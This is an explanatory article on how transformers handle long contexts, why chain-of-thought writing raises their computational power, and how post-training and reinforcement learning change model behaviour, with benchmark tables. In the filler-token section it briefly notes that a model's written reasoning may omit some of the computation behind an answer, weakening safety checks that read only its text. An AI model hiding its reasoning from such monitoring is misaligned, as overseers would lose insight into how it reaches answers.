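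Attention needs information about order, since multiplying queries with keys does not by itself take account of where the tokens are. Many models use rotary encoding, which splits queries and keys into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to its position. If a query at position m and a key at position n start with the same pair, of length 1, their product after rotation is

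cos((m − n)θ)

where θ is the angle per position. The product depends only on the distance between the tokens. Other pairs use other values of θ, which allows the network to distinguish short distances from long ones. At distances longer than any in training, it has to handle combinations of angles it has never learned to use. One remedy is to squeeze the positions together. LongChat-13B, one of the models Liu and colleagues tested, fits 16,384 tokens into the range that LLaMA learned for 2,048, and its developers then trained it further on long texts.

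A longer context also means more competition, because the attention weights of each head must sum to 1. If one relevant token scores s points higher than each of N − 1 irrelevant ones, its weight is

eˢ / (eˢ + N − 1)

If the relevant token's attention score is 7 points higher than every other token's, it gets 52% of the attention among 1,000 tokens but only 1% among 100,000. To keep 52%, its lead would have to grow by about 4.6 points. Accuracy need not fall this fast, because an attention head can learn to produce larger score differences and models have many heads. Irrelevant text that resembles the answer is a more serious problem, since a passage with the same score as the right one gets just as much attention. Tokens compete in this way in any model that uses ordinary softmax attention, whereas the position encoding is a design choice.

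Liu and colleagues measured how well models used information at different positions in the prompt. They gave the models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The table shows the results with 20 passages, which made a prompt of only about 3,000 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

| Model (accuracy in %) | No passages | Only the right passage | Right passage 1st of 20 | 10th of 20 | 20th of 20 |
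|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 88.3 | 75.8 | 53.8 | 63.2 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 76.1 | 59.9 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 81.9 | 53.7 | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 83.4 | 68.6 | 55.3 | 55.0 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did slightly worse when the passage containing the answer was in the middle of 20 passages than when it was given no passages. Its long-context version had almost the same scores, so the larger window did not help it use the same text. Moving the right passage affected Claude-1.3 much less than adding the other 19, which lowered its score by 16 points even when the right passage was in the best position.

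The position effect has several possible causes. It doesn't require instruction training, because the base model MPT-30B also did worse with information in the middle of its input. The mask may contribute, since Flan-UL2, whose encoder is unmasked, differed by only 1.9 points between its best and worst positions on inputs no longer than the 2,048-token sequences it was trained on. The weakness returned on longer inputs, so training on long texts probably matters too. MPT-30B was trained on a trillion tokens in sequences of 2,048, but only 50 billion in sequences of 8,192.

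*Found in the Middle* (2024) gives more direct evidence from cases where a Vicuna model with 7 billion parameters failed to use a passage in the middle of its input. The model's answers strongly favoured the first passage, and correcting its attention for this bias helped it find the right one. The pattern also varies between models. In tests with up to 128,000 tokens, *HELMET* (2024) found that models generally did best when the relevant text was near the end, and that on long inputs they often did better when it was in the middle than at the start.

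### Advertised and usable length

By 2025, models accepted far longer inputs and did very well on the usual "needle in a haystack" test, which hides a sentence in a long text and asks about it. The question often shares words with the hidden sentence, which makes the sentence easy to find. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) ran variations of this test on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It kept each question and its answer the same and changed only the amount of surrounding text.

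In Chroma's needle test, accuracy fell as the text got longer, and it fell faster when the hidden sentence was less similar to the question. The models did well on these less similar pairs in short texts, so the pairs themselves were not too hard. Chroma also added misleading sentences. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, one such sentence gave advice from a college professor. Adding one misleading sentence lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. Unlike Liu and colleagues, Chroma found that the hidden sentence's position had no notable effect. Models did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays, which is hard to explain by competition alone.

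Chroma also tested models on 306 questions about long chat histories. The models received either the full history, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, which averaged about 300. Every model did better with only the relevant parts, and a gap remained even when models could reason before answering. Some of the loss came from caution. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, replied that the history did not give the dates it needed, although it did. Chroma sells retrieval tools, so it has an interest in showing that long contexts work badly, but it published its code. The study does not identify what causes the loss in longer contexts.

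These results show why the advertised window, the longest input a model accepts, is a poor measure of how much text it can use. A better measure sets a required accuracy τ:

usable length = the largest n for which accuracy is at least τ at every length up to n

A model that accepts long inputs does not necessarily use them well. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) introduced an independent leaderboard at Stanford for this reason, but most figures for the newest models come from their developers. Many developers report MRCR v2, which tests whether a model can find the response to a particular request in a long conversation that contains several similar ones. The version with eight similar requests is among the hardest.

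*Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window* (Buntz, 2026) collects Google's results for Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scores for the two Opus models come from allthings.how, which cites Anthropic's system card. The last two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026.

| Model (MRCR v2 score in %) | Shorter input | Longest input |
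|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77 at 128,000 tokens | 26.3 at 1 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 18.5 at 1 million |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9 at 256,000 | 78.3 at 1 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 at 256,000 | 32.2 at 1 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 at 256,000–512,000 | 73.8 at 512,000–1 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 at 256,000–512,000 | 96.3 at 512,000–1 million |

If the required score is 70%, Gemini 3 Pro meets it at 128,000 tokens but not at a million, while Opus 4.6 meets it at both lengths in the table. Only GPT-6 Astra meets a 90% requirement near a million tokens. The comparison is rough because the companies ran the tests themselves, and OpenAI reports its best score across all levels of reasoning effort.

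The two Opus models have the same window, and the newer one was better at software engineering but much worse at this test. A change in training may explain the drop, though the scores don't rule out a change in architecture. GPT-6 Astra's result makes it hard to argue that transformers must lose information at this length, at least when finding something specific. But aicentral's *The million token models* reports that on HELMET most models got worse at summarising beyond 32,000 tokens.

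The computation needed for long contexts depends more on the architecture. Ordinary attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the input roughly quadruples this work. Sparse attention reduces it by attending only to selected tokens, which also reduces the competition for attention. But if the selection leaves out a relevant token, the attention head cannot retrieve anything from it. SoylentNews notes that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp uses this method, but its selection step still has to compare all the tokens. The startup Subquadratic claims to have avoided this and to handle 12 million tokens, with a score of 83 on MRCR v2, but these are the company's own figures.

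For most users, the easiest remedy is a shorter prompt. A search tool can pick out the relevant passages, and a harness can summarise or discard old parts of a conversation. Either can leave out something important, but adding more text to be safe may bring little benefit. When Liu and colleagues gave models 50 search results instead of 20, accuracy rose by only about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude-1.3. They suggest moving the most relevant results towards the start of the prompt or leaving out the weaker ones.

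## Why writing out steps lets a model solve harder problems

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long its prompt is. GPT-3, for example, has 96. Each layer can build only on the results of the layers below it, which limits how many calculations can depend on one another before the model produces the next token. Some problems need more of these dependent calculations as the input gets longer. A model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, because each token it writes is added to the context and fed back through all the layers.

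### The limit on one forward pass

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) makes this limit precise by proving that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. The class is defined by circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into an output. A gate in a TC⁰ circuit can count how many of its inputs are 1 and, for example, output 1 if at least five are. The number of gates can grow with the length of the input, but no faster than some fixed power of that length. The depth, which is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, must stay the same. TC⁰ therefore contains problems that enough processors working in parallel could solve in a fixed number of rounds, such as multiplying two long numbers or adding up a long list.

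The proof assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows only with the logarithm of the input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to much higher precision than any practical network uses. Lower precision makes the limit stricter. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that if every number has a fixed number of bits and the network rounds after each addition, it can solve only a smaller class of problems, those solvable by circuits whose gates cannot count. On long enough inputs, such a network could not determine whether the number of ones is odd or even. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the theory, notes that essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought still place them inside TC⁰.

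To show that a problem is too hard for one forward pass, we also need to know that it lies outside TC⁰, and here the theory depends on an unproven assumption. The class NC¹ allows circuit depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, but limits each gate to two inputs. It contains every problem in TC⁰. Most complexity theorists believe that it also contains problems outside TC⁰ (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹), but nobody has proved it.

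### Following a ball through swaps

One of the hardest problems in NC¹ resembles a shell game. A ball starts under the first of five cups, someone repeatedly swaps two cups, and the task is to say where the ball ends up.

| Swap | Position of the ball |
|---|---|
| Start | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 2 and 5 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 |
| 4 and 5 | 5 |
| 2 and 5 | 2 |

The first swap of 2 and 5 doesn't affect the ball, but the second moves it. You can't tell whether a swap moves the ball without knowing where the earlier swaps left it. If the model writes the ball's position after every swap, each new position depends only on the last one written and the next swap, which a few layers can find and combine. This splits one long calculation into many short ones, so the number of layers no longer limits the number of swaps.

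The network could also use fewer dependent steps by combining neighbouring swaps into pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, without using the ball's position. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 for about a million, so a model with 96 layers might have enough depth for any list of swaps that fits in its context. The theory rules out only a network that works for inputs of every length, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that transformers may solve such problems easily when the input is small.

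Even if a shortcut exists, training may not find it. Li and colleagues trained small transformers to combine long series of rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing one of five positions. The networks that wrote steps did well, but they had also seen the intermediate results during training, which could have helped by itself. The researchers therefore trained a third group to predict the same intermediate results without feeding them back into the context. These networks also did poorly. However, networks trained the third way did well at adding numbers modulo 7, a task in TC⁰, on inputs of moderate length, even with few layers. This is good evidence that feeding the results back matters, though the networks were small and each learned only one task.

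### How power grows with the number of steps

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer either kind of problem directly at every length, unless its width grows faster than any power of the input length. With written steps, one small network is enough. It needs five layers for arithmetic and four for equations, however long the problem is. To work out 7 × (6 − 4) + 1, for example, it would write "7 × 2 + 1", then "14 + 1", then "15", doing one operation per line and copying the rest. (The proof uses arithmetic modulo a prime number, so that every number can be a single token.)

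Feng and colleagues explain the difference by "effective depth". With L layers and T written tokens, the longest chain of dependent calculations can pass through about

L × (T + 1)

layers. For a model with 96 layers, 100 written tokens raise this from 96 to 9,696. Only the choice of token goes back to the first layer, however. Later tokens can also attend to the vectors of earlier ones, but a vector from layer 50 is available only from layer 51 upwards. A result that the model has not written down therefore cannot start again at the bottom.

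*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how much computational power a transformer gains from different numbers of steps on an input of n tokens.

| Number of written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more, with no known problem where it helps |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the swaps |
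| About n² | Also whether a route leads from one point of a one-way network to another |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in such a number of steps |

Li and colleagues explain why the few steps in the second row add little, even though they increase the effective depth. If the model chooses between two tokens at each step, ten steps allow 1,024 chains. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. With log₂ n steps there are only n chains to check, so the circuit stays small and its depth stays fixed, but with n steps there are 2ⁿ chains, far too many for a small circuit to check.

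They also prove that T steps are enough to imitate any circuit with T gates. At each step, attention fetches the inputs of one gate, the feed-forward layer computes the gate's output, and the model writes the result as the next token. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a transformer with no limit on the number of steps can imitate any computer program. In practice, the context window limits the number of steps.

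These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training on text would produce them. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 construction needs an idealised form of attention and small changes to the mask and to how the network rescales its vectors. Li and colleagues' construction uses a different network for each input length. Experiments by Feng and colleagues give some evidence that step-by-step solutions can be learned, since their transformers learned them from enough demonstrations and also did well on longer inputs. Transformers that had to answer directly always failed, with accuracy mostly below 60%.

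### The prompting experiments of 2022

The practical discovery came before most of this theory. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the intermediate steps to each answer in ordinary few-shot prompts. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. Instead of giving only the answer, 11, the new prompt included the steps that 2 cans of 3 balls are 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The table compares the two kinds of prompt on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school word problems, and on one-step problems. The sizes of the two OpenAI models are presumed.

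| Model (accuracy in %) | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, with steps | One-step, answer only | One-step, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-curie-001, 6.7 billion weights | 4.0 | 2.4 | 13.5 | 3.9 |
| text-davinci-002, 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | 90.9 | 88.8 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | 41.8 | 46.6 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | 87.9 | 85.6 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | 94.1 | 94.1 |

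The largest PaLM model, given eight demonstrations with worked steps, scored slightly above the previous best result on GSM8K. That result, 55%, had required a GPT-3 model fine-tuned for the task and a second model to check its answers. The large models gained nothing on one-step problems, as one would expect if writing out steps helps by dividing up a long calculation. Small models often did worse with steps because the steps they wrote were fluent but illogical, and a wrong step stays in the context, where the model treats it as given.

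The researchers also tested why the steps helped. They used LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion weights, which scored 6.5% on GSM8K without steps and 14.3% with them. It scored 6.4% when the demonstrations contained a row of dots in place of the steps, and 6.1% when they gave the steps after the answer. Steps after the answer come too late for the model to use them in working it out. Their failure to help also suggests that the demonstrations with steps first did more than remind the model of relevant knowledge. On a task that involved tracking whether a coin was still heads up after several people had flipped it or left it alone, the model scored 99.6% with steps before the answer and about 50%, which is chance, with either dots or steps after the answer.

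The exact wording of the steps mattered less on GSM8K than on some other tasks. With demonstrations by three different people, accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 14.3% to 17.6%. On the coin task, it ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on who wrote the demonstrations. For reversing a list of five items, two of the researchers could not find steps that worked, but a third wrote steps that let the model solve the task perfectly.

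Demonstrations turned out to be unnecessary. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", let the model continue, and then added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get the final answer. The table gives results for text-davinci-002 with two versions of this second phrase, one adapted to each task (such as asking for a number) and one that was always "The answer is".

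| Task (accuracy in %) | Direct, adapted phrase | Steps, adapted phrase | Direct, general phrase | Steps, general phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 10.4 | 40.7 | 12.5 | 40.5 |
| Easier word problems (MultiArith) | 17.7 | 78.7 | 22.7 | 79.3 |
| Tracking three shuffled objects | 31.3 | 52.4 | 29.7 | 52.9 |
| Tracking a coin | 12.8 | 91.4 | 53.8 | 87.8 |
| Commonsense (CommonsenseQA) | 68.8 | 64.6 | 72.6 | 64.0 |
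| Commonsense (StrategyQA) | 12.7 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 52.3 |

The added sentence contains no information about any of these tasks, so the ability to work through them must have been in the weights. Eight demonstrations with worked steps raised GSM8K accuracy further, to 48.7%, but with eight demonstrations that left out the steps, accuracy was only 15.6%.

The last row shows that such gains can be misleading. Steps seem to raise accuracy on StrategyQA by 42 points with the adapted phrase, but they lower it slightly with the general phrase. The questions have yes-or-no answers, so the 12.7% score without steps is far worse than guessing. The model probably often failed to reply in the expected form, and the large gain came from fixing that. On GSM8K and MultiArith, the gains were similar with both phrases.

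The problems in these tests were short, so a network with enough layers and the right weights could answer many of them in a single forward pass. Tracking three objects is in TC⁰ however many swaps there are, because rearrangements of three objects, unlike those of five, have a structure that allows a parallel solution. The limit on a forward pass therefore doesn't explain all these results. The experiments show that these models, with the weights they had learned, did much better when they worked one step at a time.

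### Steps that connect separate facts

One reason may lie in the training data. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) uses the example question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's page about France names the capital and its page about Paris describes the climate, but few texts connect the climate directly with "France's capital". A model that first writes that the capital is Paris can then use two connections it has seen often.

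In symbols, suppose a model knows A and has to predict C, and B lies between them. If A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) · P(B | A)

with the sum over all values of B. Say that B is true with probability 0.8 when A is true, and that C is true with probability 0.9 when B is true and 0.2 when it is false. The probability of C given A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. Now suppose the training data contain A with B and B with C, but never A with C. In the theorem by Prystawski and colleagues, the best direct prediction of C from A is 0.5, because the training data give the model no reason to prefer either value. A model that goes through B gets closer to 0.76. In practice, their models tended to fall back on how common C was overall.

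The theorem assumes no limit on the network's depth. It compares all possible probability distributions, so it gives a second reason for writing out steps, one that would hold even if a forward pass could compute anything. It assumes a simple chain of variables and training data that contain only neighbouring pairs.

To test the idea in transformers, the researchers created ten artificial worlds of 100 linked yes-or-no variables and trained models on a million short samples from each. In each world, 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared together in training. Writing down intermediate variables made predictions for these pairs more accurate, but only when each training sample had contained variables that were close to one another in the network of links. The intermediate variables that the models chose themselves worked about as well as the ideal ones. Training on samples of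 nearby variables and then reasoning through intermediate ones needed much less data than training on samples with all the variables.

Chan and colleagues found that repeated rare items in the training data encourage in-context learning, whereas for writing out steps, the property that matters is which items occur together. This suggests that steps should help most when a question combines facts from different kinds of text, and least when some document already answers it directly. The hypothesis is harder to test in a large language model because it is hard to count which ideas have appeared together in its training data.

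### What meaningless tokens can do

If a model wrote only dots before its answer, it would still run more forward passes, and attention at the answer could read the vectors computed at every dot. But the dots are the same whatever the model computes, so they carry no intermediate result back to the first layer. They allow more parallel work without adding dependent steps. A transformer with these filler tokens therefore stays within TC⁰, as long as their number grows at most polynomially with input length. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, such a transformer can't follow the ball through arbitrarily many swaps.

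Extra parallel work can still be useful. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small transformers on 3SUM, a problem that asks whether any three strings of digits in a list add up to zero in every place, keeping only the last digit of each sum. The strings 12, 34 and 64 do, because 1 + 3 + 6 and 2 + 4 + 4 both make 10. A list of 12 strings has 220 possible triples, but attention compares only two positions at a time. Each filler dot can add up one of the 66 pairs, and the next layer can check whether a third string completes it.

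A four-layer model with 34 million weights reached 100% accuracy with fillers and failed without them, even with five times as many training steps. It reached 94% on a second task, where the strings were in a code that the model could identify only from the last token of the input. A question that comes after a long document poses the same difficulty. The filler in this second task included another copy of the input.

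The models learned to use the dots only when their training also included written solutions that split the problem into independent parts. Ordinary solutions, in which later steps depend on earlier ones, were not enough. This could explain why earlier tests, including the one with LaMDA, found no benefit from dots. Pfau and colleagues therefore thought that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from fillers.

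Newer models gain a little from filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on questions that require two pieces of knowledge, with five demonstrations that also contained filler. When the models had to recall two facts and add them, 50 dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting up to 50 raised Kimi's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On a task about the position of letters, DeepSeek improved from 61% to 70%. Filler before the question did not help, as expected, because the causal mask prevents those tokens from attending to the question. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, also benefited from filler when an empty reasoning section at the start of its reply kept it from reasoning.

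A written chain of thought may therefore leave out some of the computation behind an answer. Pfau and colleagues saw this as a problem for safety methods that judge a model only by the text it produces. But the known gains from filler in language models are small compared with the 30 points that written steps added on GSM8K.

### Asking a model that already writes steps

Asking for steps is most useful when a problem needs several calculations or combines separate facts, and the model would otherwise answer at once. It can make answers worse when they depend on an immediate judgement. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of robot behaviour with people's ratings. When the prompt included "Let's think step-by-step", GPT-4 sometimes gave its reasons only after the score, or gave none. A stricter instruction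 made it reason first, but it still performed worse than when it wasn't asked for steps.

For reasoning models, the effect of asking is no longer the same as the effect of the steps. The gain from asking is

accuracy when asked for steps − accuracy when not asked

and in 2022 the second term usually meant an immediate answer. A reasoning model writes steps either way, so both terms now include them and the difference should be small. The steps themselves may be as useful as ever. To measure their value in such a model, testers have to suppress its reasoning, as in the experiment with Kimi K2.5.

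Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, compared plain questions, requests for steps, and worked demonstrations on seven open models from the Gemma 4, Phi-4 and Qwen3 families. Across four tests of science, mathematics and truthfulness, the larger Gemma model with a plain question had the highest weighted score, 0.776 out of 1. A smaller Gemma model with worked demonstrations scored 0.758. No prompt was best for every model, and changing the prompt changed the models' ranking. The comparison is an imperfect test of written steps, because on the truthfulness questions even the prompts meant to encourage reasoning allowed only an answer.

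Writing out steps also takes time, because each token requires its own forward pass and 1,000 tokens of reasoning require 1,000 successive passes. If a reasoning model has already worked out the answer, a request for steps may only make it write the explanation again. Long reasoning can also lower a measured score when the final answer is missing or hard to find in the output. Manik and Wang traced some of the apparent failures of Phi-4-Reasoning on mathematics to this problem, so the low scores do not show that the model was unable to do the calculations.

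## How post-training changes what prompts do

Reasoning models write out steps without being asked because post-training has made such steps likely after a difficult question. Earlier kinds of post-training had the simpler effect of making a plain request enough, whereas a base model needs a prompt that looks like the start of a document containing the answer, such as an answer key. Researchers disagree about how much of this change is new ability and how much is ability the base model already had, which a better prompt could also have elicited.

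### From documents to requests

Users of GPT-3 seem to have learned to avoid plain requests. When OpenAI started training models to follow instructions, it had to ask its labellers to write such requests because customers rarely sent them to GPT-3.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe that training in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. First, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written responses to about 13,000 prompts. Next, labellers ranked alternative responses to another 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences. Finally, the fine-tuned model wrote responses to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

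Labellers preferred InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time. When GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt to help it follow instructions, they still preferred InstructGPT's output 71% of the time, so prompting recovered only part of the difference. They also preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the full GPT-3, with 175 billion.

The new behaviour also extended to tasks that were rare in the training examples. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English. GPT-3 could do these tasks too, but it needed more careful prompting. This suggests that the training taught the model to treat text as a request, and that the model already had much of the skill needed to carry out the request.

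The kind of request used in training mattered as well. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on two large collections of academic language tasks with instructions. On prompts sent by customers, labellers preferred these models to a baseline trained on human-written responses less than 30% of the time, compared with 73% for InstructGPT. InstructGPT's training also lowered scores on some public tests, including translation from French, although mixing in more pretraining text greatly reduced the drop.

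### Is the change superficial?

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. Under this hypothesis, alignment (training a model to be a helpful assistant) teaches it which format to use with people, so a small number of examples should be enough.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. It fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens in all, without reinforcement learning. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained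 on human feedback. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. Adding 30 example conversations to its training data greatly improved its ability to hold a dialogue.

The 43% includes ties, so people preferred GPT-4's responses to LIMA's in most cases. Fine-tuning also changed LIMA's weights, so the result doesn't show whether the model could have behaved the same way without fine-tuning.

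In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how much post-training changes a model's token predictions. They had Llama-2-chat answer 1,000 requests. At every position in each answer, they gave the base Llama 2 model the request and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. That token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The predictions differed most on words such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and the differences shrank as the answer went on.

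This comparison favours the base model, which never had to start an answer by itself. After a few words, its context already contained the beginning of an assistant's reply, which works as a prompt. The remaining 7.8% of positions would be about 16 tokens in a 200-token answer, and one of them can change how the rest of the answer continues. An answer that starts with "Sorry" is unlikely to continue like one that starts with "Here are".

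The better test is whether a base model can produce whole answers from a prompt alone. Lin and colleagues wrote a fixed 1,011-token prompt called URIAL. It describes a helpful, honest assistant and gives three sample requests with ChatGPT-style answers, which have a friendly opening, a list where suitable and a short summary. GPT-4 graded the resulting answers for helpfulness, clarity, accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded their safety.

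| Model (average score out of 5) | Base model, simple template | Base model, URIAL prompt | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Safety accounted for nearly all of the remaining gap for the smaller Llama 2. The base model scored 4.29 on safety with the prompt, while the chat version scored 5.00. With eight examples, the base model reached 4.97 on safety but did slightly worse on everything else.

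These scores depend on style as well as substance, and the three sample answers are structured in a way that a grader looking for clarity and engagement might like. Still, people comparing pairs of answers agreed with the automatic judgments 87.8% of the time. Open models, including those with the URIAL prompt, remained weak at mathematics and programming, and Lin and colleagues accept that these tasks may still need fine-tuning.

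Later critics questioned what such experiments can prove. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that they show superficial methods can achieve some degree of alignment, but don't measure how much of ordinary alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. Supporters also make different claims. Some cite the small number of training examples, others the small number of weights that have to change, and others the success of prompts. For instance, LIMA's 750,000 tokens of training data and URIAL's 1,011 tokens of context are both "small", but only URIAL leaves the weights unchanged.

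The evidence is good for tone and format in everyday requests but much weaker for long calculations, where later training has greatly raised scores.

### Training on problems with checkable answers

For mathematics and programming, a program can replace the reward model. It compares the final answer with the known solution, or runs the code on a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. A widely used algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same problem and rates each one by its advantage:

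advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The algorithm then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The algorithm can therefore directly reinforce only solutions that the model already finds some of the time.

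To see whether such training adds abilities, researchers measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each sample for a problem is right with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score on a test is the average over all its problems. In practice, testers draw n samples, count the c correct ones and calculate the chance that a random selection of k would include at least one of them:

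pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

In a hypothetical test of 100 problems, the base model solves each of 60 problems with probability 0.1 per attempt and can never solve the other 40. Training might raise the probability to 0.5 for all 60, or it might raise it to 0.5 for 55 and leave the model unable to solve the remaining five.

| Model (score in %) | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@256 |
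|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.0 | 39.1 | 60.0 |
| Trained, all 60 improve | 30.0 | 59.9 | 60.0 |
| Trained, 55 improve and 5 are lost | 27.5 | 54.9 | 55.0 |

In the second row, pass@1 is five times as high as before, but the model can't solve any new problems. In the third, the model is much more useful to someone who asks once, although it can solve fewer problems than the base model.

### Base models catch up with more attempts

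Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. In one experiment, they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 competition math problems. The table shows the results on 821 other problems from the same source.

| Training steps (score in %) | pass@1 | pass@256 |
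|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The drop at 150 steps is about seven problems, which could easily be chance, but by 450 steps it is about 43. Five other algorithms gave similar results, with pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7%. Across tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the models they started from caught up and usually overtook them with enough attempts.

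The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had not. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a set of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base model's success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. The base model solved seven such AIME problems, and of the six they could judge clearly, five had at least one valid solution. The pattern was the same on programming problems, whose tests are much harder to pass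 by guessing.

However, their choice of prompt probably exaggerated the gain in pass@1. They gave the base models no worked examples, to avoid affecting the models' reasoning, and the replies were often badly formatted or meaningless. A few examples might have fixed many of these replies, in which case some of the gain came from learning the test's required format.

In distillation, a model trains on reasoning written by a stronger model. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model however many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can add new patterns of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning mostly makes existing ones more likely.

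### Getting the same reasoning by sampling

If training only makes good solutions more likely, a different way of sampling from the base model might do the same. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by raising the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. With α = 4, which they found worked best, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

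Lowering the temperature, the usual way to make output less random, applies the power to each token separately, which can favour a different answer than applying it to complete answers. Suppose an answer starting with A has probability 0.4, and two answers starting with B have 0.3 each. At the first token, B has probability 0.6, and the fourth power increases its share to 84%. If we apply the power to complete answers, A gets 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and the two B answers together get 2 × 0.3⁴ = 0.0162, so A has a 61% share.

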